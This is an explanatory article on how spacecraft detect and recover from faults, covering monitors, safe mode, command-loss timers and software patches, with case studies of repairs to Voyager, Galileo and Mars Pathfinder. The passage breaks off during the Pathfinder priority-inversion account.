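# How space missions detect and recover from faults after launch, and what this shows about AI alignment

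## How a spacecraft detects a fault and keeps itself alive

Fault protection is the hardware, software and procedures that detect faults on a spacecraft and respond to them. Robotic probes need it because nobody can reach them to make repairs. A *fault* is a defect or wrong state in a part, a program or a command. It may lead to a *failure*, the loss of a function the mission needs. For example, a valve that sticks open is a fault, and it leads to a failure if it causes the tank behind it to burst.

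Alternating sunlight and shadow heat and cool a spacecraft's structure until parts warp, radiation degrades the electronics, and damage from the factory can show up after launch. People also cause faults. *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists errors such as commands that accidentally switch off a radio, or that turn on more devices than the power supply can support. Morgan wrote the paper as an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which has built and flown many of NASA's planetary probes.

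Operators on the ground help detect and respond to faults. They read *telemetry*, the measurements of its own condition that a craft sends to Earth, and send back instructions and software over a radio path called the *command link*. This loop is slow, and distance is only one of the reasons. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) traces a deep-space fault from the craft to the operator and back. The craft may store a reading for hours or days until its next scheduled contact. Ground computers then have to decode it, and people have to notice it, discuss it, write commands and get them approved. They may then have to wait for a free antenna. The 2012 text is a draft that NASA had not yet approved, but *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management* (2017) treats the handbook as the agency's central authority on the field's vocabulary.

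JPL's rule is therefore to automate a response on board only where operators on the ground could not act in time, or could not practically act at all. Operators handle all other responses themselves, and in both cases they diagnose the cause and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

Designers decide what to protect by first listing what can break. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the usual method, failure modes and effects analysis. For each way a part can fail, engineers work out the effect on the part, the spacecraft and the mission, and then grade its severity. NASA warns against relying on this list alone, because nobody can know that it is complete for a system of even moderate complexity. It advises engineers to also work from the top down, by identifying the functions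 the mission cannot do without, such as power and pointing, and protecting them whatever the cause of the fault.

### From a reading to a response

The basic unit of fault protection is the monitor, a piece of software or circuitry that checks one condition. It compares a measurement with a threshold and counts how many times in a row the measurement is on the wrong side. When the count reaches a set number, the monitor requests a response.

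Suppose a monitor reads the voltage of a 28-volt power line once a second and triggers a response after three readings in a row below its threshold of 25 volts. A reading of 24.6 raises its counter from zero to one. If the next reading is 27.9, the counter returns to zero.

Engineers call the counter a persistence filter, or a "three-strike" counter. They use it because a single reading is weak evidence of a fault. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and every sensor has some noise. Morgan adds that the filter can also give a device the time it may need after switching on to produce meaningful readings, and can let a different monitor respond to the fault first. Some monitors also detect a dead sensor and ignore it.

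A fixed threshold suits a quantity that ought to stay within a band. It suits orientation badly, because a healthy craft turns all the time. There the monitor can compare each reading with a prediction. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) does this with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the craft's motion and predicts what each sensor should read next. The test statistic is the normalised innovation squared (NIS). For a single sensor it comes to

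NIS = (reading − prediction)² ÷ (expected variance of that difference)

and the monitor raises an alarm when NIS exceeds a threshold γ. Say the filter predicts a turn rate of 0.50 degrees per second, the gyroscope reads 0.58, and the usual error is 0.02. The difference is four times the usual error, so NIS is 16, and with γ set at 9 the monitor raises an alarm. A second version of the test averages NIS over a run of readings, which picks up a small error that persists without ever tripping the single-reading test. Engineers can also compute the statistic for each sensor separately. That identifies the faulty one, and the filter then carries on with the readings from the others.

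Newer work tries to replace hand-set limits with learned ones. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) adds a neural network to the fault protection of a satellite's attitude and orbit control. The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, so engineers can treat telemetry it reproduces badly as a sign of something abnormal. The paper argues that even an accurate black-box detector would leave operators knowing too little about why it had raised an alarm, so it attaches explanatory information to each detection. Its anomalies are synthetic, so the results do not show how such a detector would handle faults on a real mission.

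What a response looks like is easiest to see in a case. Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, drew its electricity from three generators heated by decaying plutonium. Morgan describes the programmed reaction to a short circuit in one of them:

1. The power subsystem detects a voltage below the threshold for longer than the persistence filter allows.
2. It isolates all three generators, cuts power to every non-essential device, brings the voltage back into range and switches on the essential equipment, including the main computer. It also sets three status flags.
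3. Once the main computer is running, its fault-protection software reads the flags, reconnects the healthy generators and clears the record of the event.
4. The same software then puts the craft into safe mode.

The power subsystem has to carry out the first recovery steps, because a computer without power cannot run a rescue program. These steps also have to be quick, because the computers' memory loses its contents if the voltage stays low.

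### Escalation, restarts and safe mode

Most fault responses are less drastic than safe mode. JPL lets a subsystem handle its own faults as long as the fix does not affect any other subsystem, and reserves the main computer's software for faults that affect the whole craft. A typical response starts with a local remedy, such as resetting the device or repeating the operation. If the fault persists, the software switches to a backup unit. If that fails too, or no backup exists, it puts the craft into safe mode. Mobility Engineering's *Methodology for Designing Fault-Protection Software* (2006) describes the conditions for each step, including the maximum number of retries, the urgency of the fault, whether it is hazardous or ordinary, and whether backup hardware is available.

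Software can often take these steps without establishing what went wrong. If a unit misbehaves, it is usually enough to stop using it.

The backups are one form of *redundancy*, meaning spare parts or alternative ways of doing the same job. NASA gives the example of a craft with five reaction wheels, the spinning masses that turn it, when it needs only three. Identical spares protect well against random breakage but not against a design flaw, since all five wheels share it. A different kind of backup can help with a design flaw. For example, thrusters can take over from a failed wheel, though this uses propellant. Computers also use redundancy by storing extra bits with each piece of data, which lets them detect and repair a flipped bit. A computer that has produced suspect results can also return to a saved earlier state and repeat the calculation.

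All of this depends on the software running, and software can freeze. Engineers therefore add a *watchdog timer*, a counter that runs down towards zero and that working software resets at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer. A restart clears many temporary errors, but it doesn't fix a fault in something the computer loads every time it starts. The craft may then restart repeatedly, as the Mars rover Spirit did in 2004.

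The most general response is *safe mode*, a minimal state in which a spacecraft maintains power, temperature and radio contact while it waits for instructions. NASA's *Fault Protection*, one of the agency's guides to preferred practice, says safe mode is meant to keep the hardware safe and maintain a working uplink and, with some exceptions, a working downlink. To enter safe mode, the software cancels the stored command sequence and switches off nonessential equipment. On JPL spacecraft, it also turns the craft to a thermally safe orientation and switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but does not need precise pointing.

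NASA classes safe mode as a change of goal. The craft suspends its scientific work and keeps only the functions it needs to survive. A good safing design has to cope with a loss of power or pointing whatever the cause, including causes nobody anticipated. NASA also cites a rule from its Goddard Space Flight Center that the fault that triggered safe mode must not be able to undermine it.

Spacecraft depend so much on safe mode because it can hold the craft steady while people work out what to do next, even when the craft has no specific response to the fault. JPL does not usually require automatic fault protection to cover design errors in hardware and software, operator errors or sabotage, although designers may cover them where practical. Yet NASA, drawing on databases that trace failures to their causes, attributes roughly 80 to 90 percent of failures to human faults. Even if that figure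 is only loosely right, most failures start with the kind of fault for which a spacecraft is least likely to have a specific response.

*Space AI* (2025), a review of artificial intelligence in space systems, describes on-board recovery today similarly. The spacecraft isolates the suspect component, returns to a configuration known to be safe, and keeps essential functions running until ground teams can verify the situation. Learned policies can propose recovery strategies in simulation, but the review recommends using them in operations only with verification, fallbacks and clear limits on their authority.

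### The command-loss timer

Safe mode is of little use if operators cannot reach the spacecraft. The receiver may have failed, the antenna may point the wrong way, or someone may have sent a command that turned the radio off. The cause may also be on Earth, such as a broken ground antenna or interference. These problems all look the same from on board because the spacecraft receives no commands in any of these cases.

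The *command-loss timer* counts down from a preset value, usually several days on JPL craft, and resets each time the craft receives a command from Earth. If it reaches zero, the software treats the command link as broken and starts changing the craft's configuration, pausing after each group of changes.

Cassini's version started with safe mode, which turned the large antenna towards the Sun. Seen from Saturn, Earth never appears more than about six degrees from the Sun, so the craft only had to find the Sun to point the antenna roughly at Earth. The software then waited 15 hours while operators could try to regain contact. If no command arrived, it began to swap radio units, waiting five to seven hours between groups of changes. It then changed antennas and finally switched to the second main computer before repeating the cycle. The first command to get through stopped the process, reset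 the timer and left the craft in whatever configuration had worked.

Morgan notes that the software disables JPL's other fault responses after their final action, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response repeats without limit because, if it stopped while the link was still down, nobody could command the craft to start it again.

Operators also have to send a command before the timer runs out, even in a week when the mission needs none, or a healthy craft will start swapping its radios.

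### Changing the software after launch

A backup computer cannot fix a software error if it runs the same program. Engineers fix the error with a *patch*, a change made to the software after launch. Patching is risky because a computer that restarts into a broken program may never accept another command.

Engineers commonly guard against this in two ways. They put a small boot program in memory that ordinary commands cannot overwrite. It loads the main software at every restart, and on many craft it can also receive new software if the main software is unusable. Engineers also store the main software in two or more copies, called images. Before loading an image, the boot program computes its checksum, a short number derived from the entire contents that will almost certainly differ if any part has changed. If the first image fails the check, the boot program tries the second. Designs vary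 a good deal, and early probes had too little memory for some of this.

With those protections in place, a cautious patch goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers reproduce the fault on a ground copy of the spacecraft, which may be a duplicate computer with simulated sensors or a simulation in software throughout.
2. They write the patch and run it on the copy, both in normal operation and with deliberately injected faults.
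3. They transmit it, often in pieces over several contacts, into memory that the running program does not use.
4. The craft computes a checksum of what it has received, or sends the contents back, and engineers compare the result with the original.
5. A separate command activates the new version, usually through a restart. The old image stays in place.
6. Engineers watch the telemetry, and go back to the old image if the new one misbehaves.

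Sending a patch and activating it in separate steps provides much of the protection, because a patch corrupted by noise on the way is harmless until the spacecraft runs it. The weak point is the ground copy of the spacecraft, which lacks a decade of radiation damage and reproduces only the faults that engineers already understand well enough to imitate.

NASA advises projects to plan early for test benches on which engineers can inject faults. Researchers also study how to deliver software updates, because satellites in low orbits pass over a given ground station only briefly. *SatMend* (2026), a paper on using language-model agents to repair satellite software, discusses an existing update system that sends only the differences between two versions and rebuilds the full program on board. SatMend itself keeps a repair session open across gaps in contact, so the work does not have to restart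 after an interruption.

### When stopping would lose the mission

Safe mode works only if the craft can safely stop its planned activities, as it can for most of a flight. A probe coasting between planets will keep coasting, and many faults then take a long time to do lasting harm. NASA therefore recommends safe mode as the default response to any failure in free flight for which the craft has no specific remedy.

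A *critical event* is a manoeuvre, such as a landing or an orbit insertion, that must work at a set time and can't be repeated, or only with great difficulty. A probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine within a short window to slow down enough to enter orbit. If its software reacts to an overheating sensor by cancelling the manoeuvre and shutting equipment off, the probe survives but flies past the planet. During a landing, the craft has no safe state to enter until it is on the ground.

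Engineers call the two requirements *fail-safe*, which means preserving a vital subset of functions, and *fail-operational*, which means continuing without loss of function. NASA asks for fail-operational behaviour in most critical events. JPL puts completing a critical event ahead of the spacecraft's safety until the event is over.

Operators can use software flags to disable a monitor or a response that does not suit the event. If a fault response would interfere with the command sequence then running, the software may cancel a routine sequence, which stays cancelled until people restart it, but it only pauses a critical one, which continues by itself once the response has finished.

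Faults during entry, descent and landing become critical within seconds, sometimes milliseconds, so the spacecraft must detect and respond to them without human help. Even a healthy craft behaves erratically during this phase, because its designers know the atmosphere only approximately and because gusts and opening parachutes jolt it. If a monitor that stays active has thresholds tight enough to catch a failing thruster, a gust may trip it. NASA advises making every function that the landing depends on either highly reliable or redundant with very fast switching. Disabling a monitor prevents it from interrupting the landing, but the craft then won't respond to a real fault of the type that monitor detects.

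Some engine burns to change orbit, however, can wait hours or days for another opportunity, which gives operators time to plan a second attempt.

### Four conditions for recovery

Whether a launched craft is beyond repair depends on the fault and on the moment. The following test is this reference's own. NASA supplies the reasoning about time, but the list is not a NASA standard. A craft can recover from a fault if:

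- someone, or some piece of software, notices the fault;
- there is time to act;
- the path for corrections still works;
- a remedy is available.

All four must hold at once. Monitors and telemetry serve the first, but they help little if people have learned to ignore their signals. NASA warns of the "normalization of deviance", in which engineers reclassify an odd reading as normal because it has done no harm so far, and links it to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

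The path for corrections from Earth includes the craft's power, pointing and receiver, and a computer that can accept new instructions. The command-loss timer and the protected boot program exist to keep that path working. For an automatic response, the path is the wiring and software between the monitor and the failed part. The remedy can be a spare unit, another way of doing the same job, a patch, or a more modest goal that the damaged craft can still reach.

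Time allows a more exact statement. Operators, or the software acting in their place, succeed only if

**time to notice + time to diagnose and prepare + signal travel time + time to take effect < time until the damage is permanent**

Signal travel time includes both directions, telemetry down and command up. The right-hand side is close to what NASA calls *time to criticality*, which is how long a fault's effects take to irrevocably compromise one of the mission's objectives. An objective can be lost long before anyone sees a failure. If a probe leaks propellant on the way to a planet, its deadline is the day when too little propellant remains for the work there, even if the engine won't be needed for another year.

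The figures below are illustrative and based on these assumptions: Mars is 11 light-minutes from Earth, a landing takes seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and the distant probe is 23 light-hours from Earth.

| | Mars landing, operators respond | Mars landing, on-board software responds | Distant probe, operators respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 10 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1 day |
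| Time to diagnose and prepare | 1 minute | 0.1 seconds | 120 days |
| Signal travel, both ways | 22 minutes | none | 46 hours |
| Time to take effect | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 1 day |
| **Total** | **about 23 minutes** | **0.9 seconds** | **about 124 days** |
| Time until the damage is permanent | 7 minutes at most, often seconds | 2 seconds | years |
| Does the inequality hold? | No | Yes | Yes |

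More skilled operators could not make the response in the first column fast enough, because the signal alone takes three times as long as the landing. Even when Mars is closest, about three light-minutes away, the round trip would take up six of the landing's seven minutes, and the remaining minute would help only if the fault struck at the very start. The response in the second column is fast enough because it involves no signal travel time, but the software can apply only the remedies that engineers installed beforehand.

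The distant probe is far easier to save, despite being far harder to reach, because engineers have years to fix it. Ten failed attempts would add only about 19 days of signal travel. The memory fault on Voyager 1 in 2023 allowed this kind of slow repair. The time is still limited, because a probe's power supply runs down and eventually ends the mission.

Distance does become decisive when a fault develops quickly. Morgan considers a valve on Cassini that fails to close after the craft has pressurised its propellant tanks. Signals from Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth, so the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading arrived. Cassini therefore carried automatic protection against excess tank pressure.

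Automation shortens the time a spacecraft takes to respond to a fault. Safe mode lengthens the time it can survive the fault by turning off nonessential equipment and pointing the craft correctly. Recovery often happens in two stages with separate deadlines. Software switches off a failing unit within seconds, which must happen before the fault seriously harms the craft. Operators restore the lost function days later, which must happen in time to meet the mission's scientific goals.

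### False alarms, missed faults and protection that does harm

Each setting of a monitor trades false alarms against missed faults. With γ at 9 in the gyroscope monitor, about one reading in 370 from a healthy sensor will exceed the threshold by chance, if the sensor's errors follow a bell curve. At one reading a second, there would be more than 200 false alarms a day. If the monitor requires three violations in a row, and the errors are independent of one another, false alarms fall to about one in 19 months.

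Requiring three consecutive violations delays detection. A fault that puts every reading over the threshold now takes three readings to register, which rarely matters in cruise but may matter a great deal during a landing. Intermittent faults take longer to detect. If a fault pushes half the readings over the threshold at random, a single-violation monitor catches it after two readings on average, while the three-strike version needs 14. Raising the threshold has a similar effect, since small and slow faults stay below it.

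Those small faults may be the more dangerous ones. NASA gives the example of a propellant leak. A large leak is easy to detect, but a smaller one can stay below the threshold until the craft has lost more propellant than it can spare. Designers still tend to treat the largest leak as the worst case.

Fault protection also adds parts and programs that can go wrong. NASA requires it to reduce a mission's overall risk, and cautions engineers against repeatedly adding more protection to protect the fault protection itself. A response can also do more harm than the fault. For example, during orbit insertion, an automatic response to an engine problem may take an irreversible step even though the craft could have overcome the problem. Software reused from an earlier mission can bring complications that don't suit the new craft or its operators.

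Fault management software is also hard to build. NASA's *Improving Fault Management for Spaceflight Missions* (2009) reports pervasive problems in its architecture, design and testing, some of which were found only in flight. One project in the handbook planned for one engineer to work on fault management half-time, but by system testing more than 14 people were working on it.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars, and what happened in its last hours is still partly inferred. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) draws on simulations of one suspected cause, a breach in the propulsion system. In that scenario, escaping propellant would have set the craft turning, and the fault protection would have responded wrongly once the craft had entered its contingency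 mode. The shortcomings of the fault protection software are better established than the breach. According to NASA, most of the software managed individual spare units and was not designed for the craft as a whole, and nobody had tested it on the actual spacecraft before launch.

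## Software repairs to Voyager and Galileo

NASA never regained contact with Mars Observer, so nobody could attempt a repair. Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data in November 2023, when it was about 24 billion kilometres away, but it could still receive commands. Engineers repaired it by radio over the next seven months.

NASA launched the twin spacecraft Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 in 1977 to study Jupiter and Saturn. Their designers planned for them to last four years. Both have since left the heliosphere, the bubble of particles and magnetic fields around the Sun.

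### Voyager 1's lost memory

Each Voyager carries three types of computer. One handles commands from Earth and another controls the craft's orientation. The third, the flight data subsystem (FDS), collects data from the science instruments and the craft's own equipment and packages it for transmission. On 14 November 2023 the data from Voyager 1 stopped making sense. Controllers could tell that the craft was still receiving commands, but it sent back only what NASA called "a repeating pattern of ones and zeros", as Scientific American's *After Months of Gibberish, Voyager 1 Is Communicating Well Again* reports.

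The fault was easy to notice but hard to diagnose, because it cut off the telemetry that engineers would normally have used to find the cause. Project manager Suzanne Dodd called it the most serious issue of her tenure. The pattern came from the telemetry modulation unit, which sits between the FDS and the transmitter, so either that unit or the FDS could have been at fault. The team thought the FDS was the more likely cause and restarted it in December, but the fault remained.

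On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command it called a "poke". According to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft*, the command reset the FDS's program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Two days later, one stretch of the incoming data looked different from the rest. It was not in the format of ordinary telemetry, but an engineer at the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, decoded it. It was a readout of the FDS's memory, including the program and its data. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* presents the readout as the purpose of the command, while EEJournal's account allows that luck played a larger part.

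The team found from the readout that about 3 percent of the memory was corrupt and traced the fault to one chip. The memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits, and each bit of a word is stored on a different chip. Each chip stores 256 bits, so the failure left one unreliable bit in each of 256 words. An instruction with an unreliable bit is useless, so the failure of one chip out of 512 made 3.1 percent of the memory (256 of 8,192 words) unusable.

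NASA could not establish whether an energetic particle had hit the chip or the chip had worn out after 46 years, but the repair did not depend on the cause. The team could normally have switched to the backup FDS, but that computer's memory had failed on 6 October 1981.

The remaining option was to move the lost code into memory that still worked, but no free stretch was long enough to hold all of it. According to NASA, engineers split the code into sections, stored them in different places, and adjusted them so they still worked together.

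Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 200-word routine used to start at address 1000, and the only free stretches of memory are 120 words starting at 3000 and 90 words starting at 5000. Engineers put the first 119 words in the first stretch, followed by a one-word jump to address 5000, where they put the other 81. They then have to find and update every instruction elsewhere that refers to the old addresses. A reference to address 1000 becomes 3000, and a reference to 1150 becomes 5031. If they miss one, the program will eventually jump into failed memory.

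JPL's engineers did this work by hand and could not run the ground tests that a cautious patch normally starts with. They had documentation for the computer's assembly language, but Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that no development tools, hardware testbeds or software emulators remained. "Verification of the code was by inspection only," he said. The risk was probably acceptable because the FDS neither handles commands nor points the antenna. A bad patch would most likely have produced more gibberish, and engineers could have sent a corrected version.

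The team started with the code that packages engineering data, which restored telemetry before the team changed any other code. It sent this first patch on 18 April 2024. Signals took about 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April engineers read the craft's health and status for the first time in five months. On 19 May they sent a command to restart the science data. NASA's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* reports that two of the four instruments returned to normal immediately and that the other two needed more work. All four were operating normally by 13 June. Popular Science's *Voyager 1 defies the odds yet again and is back online* lists the remaining jobs, including resynchronising the clocks of the three computers and maintaining a tape recorder.

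The craft sent no readable engineering data for 158 days. The two exchanges that brought back the readout and confirmed the patch took about four of those days. The team needed 108 days to reach the poke and another 46 to turn the readout into a patch.

### Three smaller repairs

An earlier fault in the same type of computer was much easier to fix. In April 2010, science data from Voyager 2 began to arrive in the wrong format. Engineers had the spacecraft send only engineering data, which they could still read, and in May they obtained a full readout of the FDS's memory. One bit had changed from 0 to 1. They made the same change on a computer at JPL and saw that its effect matched the data from the spacecraft. They then sent a command to reset the bit in place, so they didn't have to move any code. Voyager 2 was returning proper science data again about a month after the fault appeared.

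In May 2022, Voyager 1's attitude control system, which keeps the antenna pointed at Earth, was returning impossible readings even though it was still working. If the antenna had drifted, its signal would have weakened, but the signal stayed strong and the craft's fault protection did not react. Engineers found that the system had begun sending its telemetry through a computer that had stopped working years before and was corrupting the data. By the end of August, they had commanded it to use the right computer again.

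The engineers did not know why it had switched. In October 2023 they sent a patch to prevent a recurrence. They tested it on Voyager 2 first, because Voyager 1 is farther away and its data is more valuable.

The third repair overturned a diagnosis from 2004. Voyager 1 controls its roll with small thrusters, and that year the heaters on the main set lost power. Engineers concluded that they could not fix the heaters and switched to the backup set. But the fuel tubes in the spacecraft's thrusters have been clogging since 2002, according to Hindustan Times' *A light-day from home, Voyager 1 still runs on fading plutonium*, and by 2025 the team feared that the backup roll thrusters would soon fail too. The engineers re-examined the 2004 fault and suspected that a disturbance had flipped a switch in the heaters' power circuit to the wrong position.

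Testing this theory was risky because engineers had to enable the old thrusters before trying to restart the heaters. If the spacecraft had drifted too far before the heaters were working, the thrusters would have fired automatically, and firing them cold could have caused a small explosion. The team also had a deadline, because the antenna in Canberra, the only one powerful enough to command the Voyagers, was due to close in May 2025 for months of upgrades. On 20 March 2025, telemetry showed the heaters warming up.

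A remedy had probably been available since 2004, but engineers lacked the right diagnosis and looked for it only when their alternative began to fail.

### Galileo's stuck antenna

Galileo, the NASA probe that orbited Jupiter from 1995 to 2003, had a mechanical fault that no software could repair. It left Earth in October 1989 with its main antenna folded like an umbrella. When engineers commanded the antenna to open in April 1991, the motors stalled with the dish only partly open. Telemetry on the motors and the craft's spin suggested that a few of the 18 ribs had stuck to the central mast. The ribs most likely stuck because their pins had lost their lubricant, partly through vibration during truck journeys across the United States before launch.

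Engineers spent nearly two years trying to free the stuck ribs of Galileo's main antenna, without success. They turned the craft towards the Sun and away from it so that the antenna's mast would expand and shrink. They also ran the antenna's motors in thousands of short pulses and spun the craft faster.

Galileo was otherwise working, and it could still receive commands and send data through a small low-gain antenna, but only slowly. A low-gain antenna spreads its signal over a broad beam, so very little of the power reaches Earth. The main antenna would have sent about 134,000 bits per second from Jupiter, while the small one, as originally equipped, would have sent around 10.

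To raise that figure, NASA improved the receivers of the Deep Space Network and combined the signals of several antennas. New software on the spacecraft encoded the data so that receivers could correct more errors in a faint signal, which allowed rates of up to 160 bits per second. The software also compressed the data. For pictures, it divided the image into small blocks, described each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stored the fine ones with less precision. With compression, the link could carry the equivalent of about 1,000 bits per second.

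Each image from Galileo's camera had 800 by 800 points at 8 bits per point, or 5.12 million bits in total.

| Link from Jupiter | Bits per second | Time to send one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Main antenna, as designed | 134,000 | 38 seconds |
| Low-gain antenna, as originally equipped | about 10 | 6 days |
| Low-gain antenna, new encoding and better receivers | up to 160 | 9 hours |
| The same with compression | equivalent of about 1,000 | 85 minutes |

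Even the improved link was far too slow to send data as the instruments collected it, so Galileo recorded its observations on tape during each close pass of a moon and transmitted them over the following weeks. It had only one tape recorder, which stuck in October 1995, two months before the spacecraft reached Jupiter. Engineers got the recorder running again and wound extra tape over the section they thought was damaged. To protect it, they canceled the close-up pictures of the moon Io planned for arrival day.

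NASA estimated that Galileo could still achieve about 70 percent of its original science objectives, even though its link had less than 1 percent of the planned capacity. This was possible because scientists could choose which data to send. The estimate counts objectives met, not data returned. The losses fell mostly on work that needed many images, such as following Jupiter's weather.

Galileo reached Jupiter more than four and a half years after the antenna stuck, and engineers used that time to write new software. They installed part of it before arrival, to secure the measurements from a small probe that Galileo dropped into Jupiter's atmosphere, and the rest in spring 1996, before the first planned encounter with a moon. If the antenna had failed on arrival, the mission would have lost much of its early science while they wrote the software.

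### What made the repairs possible

All five cases met the four conditions for recovery, though Galileo met the last only with a more modest goal.

| Fault | Noticed? | Time to act? | Path for corrections? | Remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 2, flipped bit (2010) | Yes, from the data format | No close deadline | Open | Reset the bit |
| Voyager 1, false attitude data (2022) | Yes, the strong signal contradicted the readings | No close deadline | Open | Use the working computer |
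| Voyager 1, dead memory chip (2023) | At once, but the cause took months to find | No close deadline | Open | Move the code |
| Voyager 1, roll thrusters (2004) | Yes, but engineers misjudged the cause | Until the backups clogged | Open, but about to close for months | Restart the heaters |
| Galileo, stuck antenna (1991) | Yes, as soon as it failed to open | Over four years until arrival | Open, through the small antenna | None for the antenna, new software for the data |

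The path column is the most uniform because in all five cases above, the fault lay outside the equipment that received and carried out commands. This is partly a selection effect, since a spacecraft that cannot receive commands rarely becomes a famous rescue. Even Voyager 2 lost contact in 2023, when a wrong command turned its antenna away from Earth. Voyager 1's dead chip garbled the data it sent but did not stop it from receiving commands. If similar damage had struck the command computer, engineers might have had the same patch but no way to install it.

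The Voyagers had passed their last planet decades earlier, so during an outage of several months NASA lost little except some measurements of interstellar space. The same fault would have been no harder to fix during the Jupiter encounter in 1979, but by the time it was repaired, Voyager 1 would have missed most of what NASA had sent it to see.

The repairs relied mostly on spare capacity that the designers had not set aside for these faults. Voyager 1 had enough unused memory, in scattered pieces, to hold the displaced code. Galileo's computers could accept new compression software, and its tape recorder could store the data from a flyby until the slow link could transmit it. Without this capacity, engineers could have done little about the faults even after diagnosing them correctly.

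A spacecraft can also become harder to repair while nothing on board changes, because documents go missing and engineers retire. Hackaday's *The Computers of Voyager* (2024) describes how hard it is for an outsider to find technical details of the FDS, many of which seem to be disappearing. In 2024, JPL still had the instruction set on paper, but not the tools to test a patch. It also had experienced staff such as Dodd, who has worked with the Voyagers since 1984.

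### What commands could not restore

None of these repairs replaced a physical part. Voyager 1's chip stayed dead, and Galileo's antenna stayed stuck to the end of the mission.

The Voyagers' most certain limit is power. Like Cassini, they run on decaying plutonium. *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing 1 light-day* reports that their power at launch was 470 watts and that they now lose 4 watts a year. Engineers cannot slow the decay, so they can only choose what to switch off. Live Science's *NASA shuts off another Voyager 1 instrument* reports that they shut down Voyager 1's charged-particle instrument on 17 April 2026. That left two of its ten science instruments running, while Voyager 2 had three.

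Low power also makes the spacecraft's automatic fault protection riskier. Voyager 1's power dropped unexpectedly during a planned manoeuvre on 27 February 2026. According to Hindustan Times, a further dip could have triggered the fault protection to shut down equipment, and recovery would have been long and risky.

Later in 2026 engineers found a way to save power on both Voyagers. On each craft they switched off three devices and turned on three others that use less power. They had to make all the changes at once because the devices also help to warm the spacecraft, and its fuel lines may freeze if it gets too cold. The team nicknamed the operation the "Big Bang" and carried it out on Voyager 2 first, then on Voyager 1 about six weeks later, in early September. Without it, NASA would have had to turn off another Voyager 2 instrument before the end of 2026, according to Clarksville Online's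 *Voyager 2 Mission Extended as NASA Engineers Free Up Power* (2026). The power saved should keep that craft's three instruments running for at least an extra year.

Voyager 1 then had two new problems within a month. In October the Deep Space Network could not detect its signal during two scheduled contacts. The signal came back 48 hours after it was lost, before the team had sent any commands to investigate. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) says that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on automatically. Engineers had not yet worked out why contact was lost.

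On 14 November 2026, three years to the day after the earlier outage began, Voyager 1 again stopped returning science and engineering data. NASA still receives its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys the data. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, this shows that the transmitter works and that the attitude computer is keeping the antenna pointed at Earth. NASA suspects the FDS again and is examining a possible link to the October gap. On 27 November, the agency was still trying to diagnose the fault and pointed to the 2023 outage, which took until June 2024 to resolve (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

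The team has noticed the fault, and the craft can probably still receive commands, because it uses the same antenna to send and receive. The team also has some time, although the craft's power supply keeps shrinking. The remedy is still uncertain. If another memory chip has failed, engineers know how to move the code, but the last repair used some of the free memory, and the backup FDS has not worked since 1981.

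## Software repairs to spacecraft on Mars

Engineers often have less time to repair a spacecraft on Mars than to repair Voyager 1, even though Mars is far closer. Rovers run on batteries that need frequent recharging, and a fault that keeps the electronics on can drain the batteries within days.

### Pathfinder's missed deadline

Mars Pathfinder, a lander that carried a small rover called Sojourner, reached the surface on 4 July 1997. Ten days later its computer reset itself for the second time in just over three days, interrupting the transmission of a panorama. In Associated Press' *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, a JPL spokeswoman compared the problem to asking a personal computer to do too many things at once. Controllers responded by scheduling activities one after another.

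The cause was a *priority inversion*, in which an unimportant task delays an urgent one. Pathfinder's single processor switched between many programs, called tasks. Each task had a priority, and the processor ran the highest-priority task that was ready. Some tasks shared data protected by a lock, which only one task could hold at a time. Any other task that needed the lock had to wait.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low-priority weather task takes a lock that it needs for 3 milliseconds. After 1 millisecond, a medium-priority communications task with 90 milliseconds of work interrupts it. At 5 milliseconds, an urgent task becomes ready. It has 10 milliseconds of work, must finish by the 60-millisecond mark, and needs the lock. The weather task still holds the lock but cannot run, because the communications task outranks it. The urgent task therefore waits for a less important task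 that doesn't even use the lock.

The usual fix is *priority inheritance*. While an urgent task waits for a lock, the task holding the lock runs at the urgent task's priority.

| Event | Without priority inheritance | With priority inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Weather task takes the lock | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Communications task interrupts it | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Urgent task needs the lock and has to wait | 5 ms | 5 ms |
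| Weather task releases the lock | 93 ms | 7 ms |
| Urgent task finishes | 103 ms | 17 ms |
| Deadline at 60 ms | Missed | Met |

Reeves (1997), who led the lander's software team, describes the fault in *What really happened on Mars?* Eight times a second, one task scheduled exchanges of data with the instruments and other equipment, and another distributed the results. In each cycle the scheduling task checked that the distribution task had finished. On Mars the distribution task sometimes had to wait for a lock held by the weather instrument's task, while medium-priority tasks kept the processor busy. When the distribution task missed its deadline, the scheduling task reset the computer, much as a watchdog timer would. The reset preserved the data already collected but cancelled the rest of the day's activities.

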